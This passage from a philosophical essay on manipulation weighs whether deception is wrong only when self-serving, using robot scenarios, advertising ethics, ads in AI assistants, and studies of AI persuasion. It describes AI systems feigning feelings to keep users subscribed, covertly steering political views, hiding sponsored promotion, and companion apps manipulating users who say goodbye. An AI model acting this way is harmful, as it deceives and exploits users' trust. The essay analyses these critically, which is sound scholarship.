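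The ideal settings are the ones the *influencer* believes in. Noggle has lying in mind here, since a liar says what he believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. He also thinks that people should be able to tell whether they are manipulating someone. Nora is therefore manipulating Sam, because she thinks that his debt to her is irrelevant to his chest pains. If she sincerely thought he owed it to her to look after himself, the same words would be what Noggle calls non-rational counselling. In either case, whether she is manipulating him doesn't depend on her interests.

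Werner uses the example of Egon to show that selfishness isn't sufficient for manipulation on this theory either. Egon values only the satisfaction of his own desires and is convinced that other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal when they serve him. He lies and plays on people's emotions whenever it is useful. Since he never moves anyone away from what *he* considers ideal, he isn't a manipulator under the 1996 theory. Werner regards this as a serious problem. Noggle had already accepted a milder version of it, in which children sulk because they sincerely believe that their wishes matter more than other people's.

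Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues against the theory with cases in which nobody tries to make anyone fall short of an ideal. In one, a politician who doesn't care about the environment gives good arguments for protecting it because voters like them, and she wins the election. In the other, a school cafeteria manager puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. Klenk thinks both are manipulating people, even though the voters have reasoned well and the pupils eat better. The politician is the less convincing example, because she seems insincere rather than manipulative.

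The 1996 theory has more trouble explaining peer pressure, and Noggle later revised it. In his 2025 book, he holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief or emotion, as before, or an *akratic* choice, in which someone acts against her own better judgement. On this view, peer pressure works because the person gives in while thinking that she shouldn't. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle concedes that it remains to be seen whether this part will convince people. One of Klenk's examples gives a reason to doubt it. Taylor, who hates drinking, drinks with his fraternity because he would otherwise lose a cheap room in an expensive city. He is under pressure, but he may have sensibly decided that the room is worth it, in which case he isn't acting against his better judgement.

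### Whose interests count

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's 1996 theory but thinks it counts too many cases as manipulation. In one of her fictional cases, an adviser tells President George W. Bush that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected, and Bush makes them for that reason. The adviser has encouraged more self-interest than he thinks proper in a president, so on Noggle's theory this is manipulation. Barnhill thinks it looks like ordinary political advice. A father who makes his daughter feel so guilty about her parents' worries that she cancels a holiday does manipulate her. Barnhill suggests that the cases differ because the adviser appeals to Bush's self-interest, while the father's guilt trip works against his daughter's.

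Barnhill first tries to repair the definition by requiring that manipulation lead the target to act against her own interests. The nurse example rules this out, because the patient is better off taking his medicine. Barnhill's final version requires that the manipulator produce a response that falls short of the ideal in a way that is *typically* not in the target's interest, or is likely not to be in the particular situation. The first condition covers the nurse, because doing things to please someone who flirts with you is presumably not a reliable way to look after yourself, even if it prevents a heart attack on this occasion. The second covers a disloyal adviser who stirs up Bush's rivalry with his opponent before a debate. The rivalry is usually useful to Bush, but this time the voters will see it and turn against him.

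Barnhill's condition is about what the target tends to lose by responding a certain way, while the own-ends claim is about what the deceiver hopes to gain. They are easy to confuse because in many familiar cases, including version A, the manipulator gains from the target's loss. But someone who, out of pure spite, guilt-trips a neighbour into giving up a holiday makes him worse off without gaining anything. A salesman who flatters a customer into buying a smoke alarm she badly needs makes money and leaves her better off. On Barnhill's account he has still manipulated her, because giving in to flattery is typically a bad way to decide what to buy. Nora's case involves neither a loss to Sam nor a gain for her.

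The own-ends claim is about the manipulator's *interests*, which do not include every goal she has. One might object that Nora does gain something, since she wants Sam to be well and will sleep better once he has seen a doctor. Renzo similarly says that someone who manipulates a person for his own good has made his happiness her own end and imposes that end on him. In this sense, anyone who deliberately steers another person serves an end of her own. But if every goal counted as an interest, the third condition would excuse nobody, and the carer in version B would be as guilty as the maker in version A.

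Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, connect manipulation with gain more closely than most philosophers do. They describe manipulation as influence that, at least in typical cases, bypasses a person's rational capabilities. They single out cases where an assistant undermines its users' reasoning in a way the users can't see and that is likely to favour "the AI, its designers or a third party". Their example is a fitness assistant that a company trained to maximise engagement. It doesn't warn a user about the risks of too much exercise, and the user is injured.

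They present this as a particularly important scenario, not as a definition, so they don't rule out unselfish manipulation. Their scenario is also wider than the own-ends claim, because the benefit can go to someone other than the deceiver and only has to be reasonably expected, whether or not anybody was aiming at it. They list who benefits and who loses as one of several considerations for *judging* an influence. Gain seems to belong there, because it can then make manipulation worse without being part of what manipulation is.

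The philosopher Felicia Ackerman gives a long list of features that people associate with manipulation, including subtlety, deceptiveness, pressure and the aim of benefiting the manipulator. But she thinks that none of these features is necessary, and that no definition will separate manipulation from other influence in every case.

### Lies that steer nobody, and steering without lies

Philosophers have treated deception as a kind of manipulation, and manipulation as a kind of deception, but both views are hard to reconcile with the cases. When a robot says it enjoyed the afternoon only so that its owner will go to bed content, nobody is steering her. Noggle's 1996 theory still counts this as manipulation, because the lie moves a belief away from the truth. Barnhill thinks simply lying to someone isn't manipulation and adds an exception for it, though she admits the exception looks ad hoc.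 She also points out that manipulation need not aim at conduct. A film can manipulate its audience into excessive sadness without being meant to make them do anything. The second condition of the own-ends claim is therefore narrower than manipulation in this respect.

Manipulation without falsehood is at least as common. Nora says nothing untrue, and Gretel already knows what Hansel wants. Iago could do some of his manipulating with accurate but irrelevant facts. Rudinow describes a man who gets two people to do what he wants but deceives only one of them. The man wants a hospital bed, so he pretends to be suicidal, and a police officer believes him and takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request.

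This limits how much the own-ends claim can protect a robot's owner. A maker could drop the line about sadness and have the robot say, truthfully, "Your daughter spent a lot of money on me." If the owner feels guilty and renews her subscription, the maker has steered her for profit just as it did in version A. The own-ends claim doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to deception.

### Indifference to reasons

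On Klenk's own theory, a manipulator chooses a way of influencing someone because it works, not because it helps that person see what reasons she has. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he calls this lack of concern negligence, and later indifference. His test is whether the influencer would have chosen another method if this one had not revealed reasons to the other person. A doctor who explains what a drug does because she wants the patient to understand why he needs it would have looked for a clearer explanation if the first one had not helped him understand. Nora started with an explanation but dropped it when it didn't work.

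The theory covers pressure as well as the cafeteria manager, who may care only about the pupils' health. Klenk also says explicitly that wanting something for one's own benefit doesn't make an influence manipulative. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine isn't manipulating its readers, even if he doesn't care about their goals. Someone can also ask for a favour purely for her own sake without being manipulative, provided she wants the other person to act on reasons he can see.

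Klenk's indifference theory is particularly useful where nobody intends to mislead. Klenk discusses automated A/B testing, in which software shows visitors rival versions of a web page and then installs whichever does best. The winner may contain a trick that the site's owner never thought of. On the trickery theory, nobody is manipulating the visitors, because nobody set out to mislead them. On Klenk's theory, the owner may be acting manipulatively, because he wanted sales and didn't care how the page produced them. Klenk adds that software can have an aim because of its function, so software that selects whatever works can itself operate manipulatively, even if it has no intentions.

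The company in version C, whose software arrived at the robot's line by trial and error, is in almost the same position as the site's owner. This is how the main accounts apply to the three versions:

| Account | A: the maker wants renewals | B: the carer wants her to take her pills | C: the software has learned what keeps the robot on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative if a hidden purpose is enough | Same as A | Manipulative if a hidden origin is enough |
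| Bypassing reason | Only on the loose reading | Only on the loose reading | Only on the loose reading |
| Pressure | Manipulative, though the pressure is mild | Same as A | Only if pressure need not be deliberate |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle, 2025) | Manipulative | Manipulative | Depends on whether the mistake must be intended |
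| The target's interests (Barnhill) | Manipulative, unless it is simply a lie | Same as A | Not manipulative |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |

The entries for A and B are the same in every row. The maker and the carer both use the robot's supposed feelings to get the owner to leave it on, so these theories provide no basis for the sharp distinction between them in the own-ends claim. A defender of the claim needs another argument for why the carer's motive excuses the deception.

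Theories of manipulation give different verdicts on Version C depending on whether they require intention. Klenk thinks his objection to the trickery theory also applies to a 2020 version of Noggle's mistake theory, which still refers to what the manipulator intends. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle describes the 2025 version as concerning how an influence operates. Under that version, the software's phrase could count as manipulative if it works by making owners believe something false.

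Noggle also discusses an algorithm very like the one in version C and sets out several possible responses. One can say that manipulation never requires intention, that the algorithm doesn't manipulate, or that it manipulates only in a loose sense. One can also blame the designer for not taking enough care to prevent manipulative results. This last response fits version C well, because the company chose longer use as the target and never checked how the software was achieving it.

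### Objections to the indifference account

Klenk admits that "revealing reasons" needs more explanation. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he says that an influence reveals reasons if it makes someone more likely to act on her reasons because she recognises them, and he allows that emotions can do this. This avoids the absurd result that only formal argument is honest, but people can still dispute whether a particular influence reveals reasons. The cafeteria manager, for example, might say that putting the fruit at eye level reminds pupils of something they already have reason to eat.

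It is also difficult to know why someone chose a particular method. Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The reason for the choice may be easier to find when software made it. In version C, the company's records would presumably show that the system was selecting for longer use, whereas the maker in version A could lie about why an employee wrote the line.

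The most serious objection is that the theory covers too much. Klenk worries that generative AI might turn out to be manipulative by its very nature, which would make the word useless for telling good systems from bad ones. The problem also arises with people. Klenk agrees with Noggle that dressing up for a job interview doesn't look like manipulation. Yet most applicants choose the suit for the impression it will make, and would wear something else if that worked better. Barnhill describes a baker who puts fresh cookies by an open window so that the smell will bring people in. She sees nothing manipulative in this, because a good smell is an acceptable reason to buy a cookie. But a baker who would have been just as happy to spray an artificial scent into the street seems to count as manipulative on Klenk's theory.

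Klenk can reply that manipulation isn't always wrong. He thinks lovers may legitimately manipulate each other, and that parents often manipulate small children. In his view, manipulation is wrong when the situation calls for persuasion instead. This makes the theory easier to accept but the charge of manipulation less serious. To show that the company in version C has wronged the robot's owner, one would still have to show that it owed her honest reasons.

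Indifference is too broad a test on its own, but this matters less if it serves only as the second condition of a claim about deception. The claim doesn't apply to the baker with real cookies, who has misled nobody, or to a robot that truthfully reminds its owner about her pills because the company has found that reminders keep people subscribed. The second condition would apply only when someone already has a false belief, and it would be met if whoever is steering them doesn't care whether they have good reasons for what they do. Both the company in version C and the carer in version B would meet it.

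## Self-interest in persuasion and advertising

The third condition of the own-ends claim is that the deceiver gains from what the deceived person does. Advertisers, shop assistants, fundraisers and political candidates also hope to gain from what their audiences do, and most people accept most of these efforts. If gain affects when deception is wrong, it must do so in a way that doesn't also make ordinary selling wrong.

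### Four ways to promote a blood-pressure monitor

Suppose a company sells a blood-pressure monitor for £30. It can advertise the monitor with the true risk of stroke for people with untreated high blood pressure, or with a figure ten times too high. The local health department, which earns nothing from the sales, also wants people to buy the monitor and has the same choice of figures.

| | True figure | False figure |
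|---|---|---|
| Company, which earns money on each sale | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Health department, which earns nothing | Not wrong | Not wrong on the own-ends claim, but many would disagree |

Self-interest alone doesn't make influence wrong. If a company prints a true figure in an advertisement only because it sells monitors, the reader has nothing to complain about, because she can see who is paying for the advertisement, she learns something true, and she is free to turn the page.

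An honest advertisement can still be one-sided. An advertisement for a blood pressure monitor might leave out that the pharmacy down the road checks blood pressure for free. The company could reply that no advertisement has room for everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar defence of "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented that push people towards the better option. Its example is a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, having to leave some facts out doesn't excuse choosing which ones in order to mislead. If the company leaves out the pharmacy so that readers will think they can't check their blood pressure without a monitor, the advertisement is deceptive even though every sentence in it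 is true.

It is harder to say whether the company's false figure is worse than the department's. Gain could make a deception worse even if it does no harm in an honest advertisement, just as three glasses of wine are harmless at dinner but make reckless driving much worse.

Even if the two false campaigns frighten the same people equally and sell the same number of monitors, the company still seems to have behaved worse. The reason may be its attitude, since it was willing to scare people for £30 each, while the department was at least trying to keep them alive. The reason may also be what each is likely to do next. The company earns its £30 whether or not the buyer needs a monitor, so it has a reason to go on frightening people with healthy blood pressure, which the department does not. On this second explanation, gain is more a sign that the deception may continue than a wrong in itself.

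In one respect the department's campaign is worse than the company's. People expect a company to talk up what it sells, so they read its figures with some suspicion. They trust a health department more, and if they discover that it lied about strokes, they may not believe what it tells them about a vaccine. The comparison therefore gives some support to the modest thesis that self-serving intent makes a wrong worse, but it doesn't support the claim that deception is wrong only when it is self-serving.

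Versions A and B of the robot's "I'll be sad if you switch me off" are the two false campaigns on a small scale. In version A the maker wants a subscription renewed, and in version B the carer wants an old woman to take her pills. Both could have pursued these aims honestly. The maker could have had the robot say, "The company that built me hopes you'll renew, and it costs £120 a year." The motive would be the same as in version A, but hardly anyone would object.

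### Whether advertising overrides autonomy

Some critics think even truthful advertising wrongs people, because it makes them want things. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". He compared the consumer to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts, then for kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash.

The philosopher Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very rarely manipulates people or undermines their autonomy. He treated a desire as a person's own if she accepts it on reflection. An advertisement may make a man want hair dye for the first time, but he probably already wanted to look younger, and he is unlikely to disown the new desire when he thinks about it. Most desires, including the desire to hear a particular symphony, similarly come from outside the person.

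Roger Crisp objected in 1987 that this pays too little attention to how the desire came about. Someone who reads about a sale and buys a jacket because she likes the colour has made up her own mind. Crisp contrasted her with the customers of a cinema that reportedly sold more ice cream after flashing advertisements on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. Those customers might have been content with their craving but would have rejected it if they had known its cause. Crisp thought much persuasive advertising is similar, because it ties a product to wishes that buyers don't know are influencing them.

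The cinema case is weak evidence because the power of subliminal messages is almost certainly wildly exaggerated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1997, Michael Phillips collected a large body of research to argue more broadly that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate how much it influences consumers.

Phillips's evidence counts heavily against Galbraith's demon analogy but less heavily against Crisp's argument, because one can object to an advertiser's attempt to get round people's judgement even if it fails. Crisp's argument also doesn't depend on who profits. A health department that flashed pictures of broccoli at cinema audiences would be using the same method as the ice-cream seller, so the third condition doesn't explain what is wrong with that method.

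### Deceptive advertisements and puffery

The obvious explanation of why deceptive advertising is wrong is that it harms customers. In *An ethical analysis of deception in advertising*, Carson, Wokutch and Cox (1985) argue that it can be shown to be objectionable by assuming only that harming others is wrong unless something justifies it. But a customer who believes a false advertisement isn't always worse off. Someone who buys a monitor because of an inflated figure in an advertisement may discover that she badly needed it.

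Attas (1999) argues in *What's wrong with "deceptive" advertising?* that a deceptive advertisement need not harm the consumer, and looks instead at what would happen to a society that permitted such advertisements. Presumably people would learn to disbelieve advertisements, including true ones, and an honest firm with a better monitor would have no way of telling anyone about it. This explains why a deception can be wrong even when it does no harm, much as jumping a queue can be wrong on a quiet day.

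The textbook chapter *Ethics in Advertising* combines several of these ideas to explain why deceptive advertising is wrong. Deceptive advertising may leave people with products that harm them or don't meet their needs. It often manipulates customers and so fails to respect them as persons. It also makes markets less efficient at matching products with the people who want them. The advertiser's profit is not among these reasons, and all of them could apply to the health department's false figure.

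Attas also asks which advertisements count as deceptive. The legal test is what a reasonable person would make of the advertisement. On an empirical reading, this standard is an objective measure of whether the advertisement misleads. Attas instead offers a normative reading, on which the standard marks where the advertiser's responsibility ends.

Neither reading depends on what the advertiser intended, so both differ sharply from the own-ends claim. A firm can fail the test if its sloppy wording misleads reasonable readers, and someone trying to swindle people can pass it if no reasonable person would believe the claims. In version D, the company's responsibility would depend on whether a reasonable owner could take the scriptwriter's joke literally.

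Reasonable people don't believe everything they read in advertisements. When a café advertises "the best coffee in the world", its customers know it hasn't compared its coffee with everyone else's. Such exaggeration is called *puffery*. It is usually too vague to check, and it isn't deceptive as long as nobody believes it or intends it to be believed. But a customer may well believe the claim "Our coffee contains twice the caffeine" and choose accordingly.

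Why do firms pay for puffery if it doesn't affect what people believe? It may catch the eye or put people in a good mood. But it may also leave some people with a vague impression that the product is good, in which case the defence that nobody believes puffery would be only partly true.

The puffery defence also depends on the audience. An engineer who buys a robot for his mother will see "Your new best friend!" on the box as puffery. But if the robot says the same words to her every morning, and she has dementia and few visitors, she may well believe them. A company that sells to people like her can't defend the claim by arguing that a sceptical adult wouldn't believe it.

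Some defenders of advertising would like to treat it as a game like poker, in which bluffing is allowed. Lecture notes on John McCall's "Deceptive Advertising" say that societies can tolerate well-defined areas of deception, and raise the question of whether advertising is one. Puffery perhaps qualifies, since everybody knows the convention, but the inflated stroke figure doesn't, because a reader who sees a medical statistic has no reason to expect bluffing.

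### When the persuader is a companion

The reader of an advertisement can normally tell from the logo and the price that somebody wants her money, so she can discount what she reads. People take a friend's advice differently, since a friend is supposed to give it for their sake. An owner who regards her robot as a friend will therefore drop the caution she would bring to a leaflet from the robot's manufacturer.

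In version A, this leaves her falsely believing that the robot will be sad and that the request comes from the robot, when in fact a company is asking her for money. She might keep the second belief even if somebody corrected the first, because a robot with no feelings could still seem to be speaking only for itself.

In an early argument from 2012, Matthias Scheutz, who works on human-robot interaction, said that a company could exploit owners' attachment to their robots by having the robots persuade them to buy whatever it wanted to promote. People grow attached to robots that move around on their own, even to vacuum cleaners that nobody designed to be lovable, although the robots feel nothing for them. Empathy and guilt normally limit how far a person will take advantage of a friend, but Scheutz pointed out that a robot need not have any such restraint.

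A leaflet has no conscience either, but nobody relies on it to have one, as people do with a friend. The company's employees can feel guilt, but they never meet the woman in her kitchen and may see only a renewal rate.

The problem that worries Scheutz can arise without deception. An owner may know that her robot is a machine and that its maker wants her to buy a new charging dock, and still find it hard to refuse. The own-ends claim doesn't cover this case, just as it doesn't cover a truthful guilt trip, unless the robot also gives her a false belief, for example that its recommendation is impartial.

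My Friend Cayla was an internet-connected doll that talked with children. In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council reported that the doll was programmed to say how much it loved various Disney films, and that the company behind its app had a commercial relationship with Disney. Germany's telecommunications regulator banned the doll in 2017, but it did so because it considered Cayla a concealed listening device.

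A five-year-old who hears a doll praise a film probably won't guess, as an adult might, that somebody paid for the praise. She would be mistaken about whose opinion she was hearing, and she couldn't discover this by watching the film, because it might still be very good.

### Advertising inside AI assistants

AI assistants are somewhere between a leaflet and a companion, since people use them both to compare washing machines and to talk about their marriages. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, checked the main products on 6 December 2026. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot show advertisements in the chat, Google puts them in its search engine's AI answers, and Amazon's Alexa presents sponsored products. Meta shows none in conversations with its assistant, but in most countries it uses those conversations to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Claude, Perplexity and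 the Gemini app have no advertising, though Google is reportedly hiring someone to bring it to Gemini.

OpenAI's advertising business has had the fastest publicly visible growth. The company began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by the end of August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers in October. Only people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see the ads, usually in a box below the answer labeled as sponsored.

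Before it started showing advertisements in ChatGPT, OpenAI set out its rules in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Its principle of "answer independence" is that advertisements do not influence what ChatGPT tells people, and the company says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI adds that it keeps conversations private from advertisers and that advertisements are not eligible to appear near topics like health or politics.

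EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a language model that reads the conversation and proposes suitable advertisements. A separate system writes the reply, which the advertisements are not supposed to affect.

If that is how it works, there is little to object to on the own-ends view. A user who asks about recipes and sees a labelled box for a grocery service knows roughly what is going on. But she can't check that it does work that way. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* relays the criticism that people without access to the training data cannot tell whether a company has tweaked the answers to favour a product, and Zoltan advises readers to treat OpenAI's assurance as a promise. If the answers did favour advertisers, the labelled box could make matters worse, because users would assume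 that everything outside it was impartial.

Anthropic has decided not to put advertisements in Claude. *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without advertisers can explore causes such as stress or habits, but one with advertisers has a reason to look for a sale, and the user would have to wonder whether its advice was meant to help her or to sell her something. Anthropic thinks that even advertisements kept separate from the assistant's answers would be a problem, because they reward a company for keeping people in the conversation.

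This argument also serves the interests of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. The argument can still be sound, just as the stroke figure was true despite the company's interest in selling monitors. But companies without advertisers can have other motives to steer people. The maker in version A has no advertisers and wants only to sell another year's subscription.

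### How well machines persuade

A hidden commercial or political purpose is more worrying if machines are good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with people across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

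Some of the human persuaders had come through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. All the debaters helped choose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. Many returned after a further eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
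|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Quantity seems to explain much of the AI's lead. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Participants could almost never tell when their partner had been inaccurate. A seller who cares only about results would therefore have little reason to check whether such a system's claims are true.

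In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more on average after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The conversations were also long and the participants had signed up for them, so we can infer little from them about a chatbot that inserts an argument while someone is planning a holiday.

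*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested that directly. The researchers built an assistant like the commercial ones and recruited registered voters in three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. They instructed one group's assistant to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

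Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller shift can't be distinguished from zero.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% never saw basic income mentioned. But scarcity wasn't the whole explanation. A passing remark is much weaker than a full argument, and people whose habits gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded than the rest.

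The covert group also rated their assistant as slightly more biased than users of the ordinary assistant rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company wanting larger effects would have to push users harder, which would make it easier to catch.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were randomly designated as sponsored. When a search engine placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot was instructed to promote them. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand only reduced the chatbot's figure to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its promotion, 40.7% still chose a sponsored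 book, and fewer than one in ten correctly identified what it had promoted.

Unlike the people in the basic-income study, these people had a choice to make and had come to the chatbot for a recommendation, so it didn't need to wait for a chance to persuade them. A companion robot whose subscription is about to expire is in much the same position, and it can raise the subject of renewal itself.

The harm in the book experiment is hard to identify. The sponsored titles were random, so they were presumably no worse on average than the others, and people were about as likely to keep their book instead of taking a dollar however they had chosen it. But when the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot, because some readers valued the book less once they knew why they had picked it.

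### A hidden agenda that achieves little

In the basic-income study, the persuasion mostly failed, but the concealment largely worked. Most users in the covert group presumably thought they were getting the assistant's ordinary answers, and this was false whether or not they changed their minds. If a company did the same to its customers to build support for a policy that suited it, this could be wrong under the own-ends claim however few people it won over, because the claim concerns the deceiver's aims. The claim therefore handles this case better than the argument that weak advertising is harmless.

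The own-ends claim is worse at explaining why Velez and colleagues did nothing wrong. They had no stake in what anyone thought about basic income, and the assistant argued against whichever way the user already leaned. Under the own-ends claim, that would be enough to excuse them. A better excuse is that the participants had joined a study, were paid for it and knew they might encounter persuasive material.

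Suppose an engineer at a chatbot company, who has no opinion about basic income and nothing to gain, secretly adds the same instruction to a product that millions of people use, just to see what happens. Hardly anyone's views change. The users still have a complaint, because they asked for help and the engineer secretly tried to influence them. That he didn't care what they ended up believing doesn't answer it. A defender of the claim could call his curiosity an interest of his own, but then the carer in version B has one too.

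## Whose ends a robot's deception serves

An engineer who secretly instructs a chatbot to argue with its users is plainly deceiving them. With other misleading sentences from machines, it is harder to say who the deceiver is. A programmer may have written the sentence, a customer may have picked it from a menu, or a training process may have produced it without anyone asking for it. Applying the own-ends claim requires identifying the deceiver, because the claim is about whether the deception serves the deceiver's interests.

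### Ulterior ends

The computer scientist Will Bridewell and the philosopher Alistair Isaac argue that robots will need to be able to deceive in order to work closely with people. Their account starts from *standing norms*, the ordinary expectations that speakers will be truthful, relevant and polite. An *ulterior motive* is a goal that can override one of these norms. As Danaher explains it, a misleading remark is deceptive only if it breaks conversational norms and serves an ulterior end.

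In an interview with Gizmodo, Bridewell gives the example of a salesperson who tells a buyer that a car's high mileage means it will last a long time. She is mistaken if she believes this, and lying if she knows that high mileage is a bad sign. The buyer can't see what she believes, but he knows that she wants to sell the car, which makes a lie more likely. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac add that when there is no ulterior motive, people should be able to resolve an apparent disagreement by asking for clarification or teaching each other something.

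The account covers more than false statements. To *palter* is to distract the hearer with an irrelevant truth. A robot might palter by thanking its owner for keeping it clean just before asking her to renew her subscription. But if a friend shows you his poem and you say he must have put a lot of work into it, Bridewell and Isaac don't consider that deception, because polite conversation allows such evasions.

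An ulterior end doesn't have to be selfish. Bridewell describes the "Scotty Principle", named after the *Star Trek* engineer, in which an employee triples her estimate of how long a job will take so that she looks brilliant when she finishes early. The false estimate also keeps her supervisor from making plans that a small delay would ruin. Isaac adds that a robot could save a life by lying to a murderer about where his victim is. Both hold that the motive helps to show that someone is deceiving, and that whether the deception is wrong depends on how good the motive is. In version B, the carer makes the robot say "I'll be sad if you switch me off" with the ulterior end of getting the owner to take her pills. On this account the carer is deceiving the owner, but on the own-ends claim the deception isn't wrong.

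### The Cyrano question

Danaher allows the ulterior end to belong to the robot or to a third party, so he thinks that anyone judging a deceptive robot should ask whose motives its signals really serve, and whether that person is benign or malicious. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Edmond Rostand's play. In the play, Cyrano loves Roxane and writes love letters to her for the better-looking Christian. Roxane loves the writer of the letters and wrongly believes that he is Christian.

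The motives behind a robot's deception may be very different from the user's. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries that therapeutic chatbots may exist to maximise a technology company's profits, while their users want emotional support.

More than one party may also be behind a robot's deception. In version B, the carer chose the sentence for the owner's health, but the maker still collects the subscription. Suppose the maker added a feature that lets carers script the robot's feelings, because care homes will pay for it. The maker then profits from deceptions that it leaves to its customers. On a strict reading, the own-ends claim gives no grounds for condemning either party, because the carer intends the false belief but gains nothing from it, and the maker profits without intending any particular belief. A defender of the claim could say that people who divide a deception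 between them can meet the three conditions jointly. This amendment seems reasonable, although it would make the carer an unwitting party to a self-serving deception.

### Robots as tools

Sætra (2021) argues in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* that a robot can't deceive anyone, but people can use it to deceive. He compares robots to elaborate costumes that their designers wear at a masquerade. He holds that a human is always the author of what a robot does, whether the producer, the distributor or the owner who uses it. Sharkey and Sharkey similarly attribute robot deception to developers, programmers and sellers. Many people seem to agree. A Frontiers science news article on Rosero's study reports that participants usually blamed third parties such as developers for a robot's deception.

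Sætra describes the complexity of modern machines as a veil that can hide the responsible person without changing who is responsible. Even if nobody could have known what a machine would do, he holds its designers responsible because they made it unpredictable.

This settles who is responsible, but not whose ends the deception serves. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite she neither wanted nor benefited from. The own-ends claim depends on this difference, but Sætra can pass over it because he doesn't think deception requires intent and is mainly concerned with its effects on the people deceived. The costume comparison works well in version A, because the maker wrote the line and speaks through the robot. It works less well in version C, where the software found the line by trial and error and the company has never seen it.

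One might reply that the company chose the goal and left the software to find the means. People often delegate this way too, as when a landlord tells an agent to get the tenants out by Friday and doesn't ask how. If the agent lies to the tenants, the lie serves the landlord's ends, and the agent meant them to believe it. If software replaces the agent and deceives the tenants, the deception still serves the landlord's ends, but perhaps nobody intended the false belief.

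### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or helper. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In each of three sets, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations.

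They then recorded how six popular apps replied to farewells, collecting 200 replies from each. The language model GPT-4o played the user and chatted for four exchanges. The app then received a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies (59%), followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Across these five apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies were manipulative. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It is a mental wellbeing app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose.

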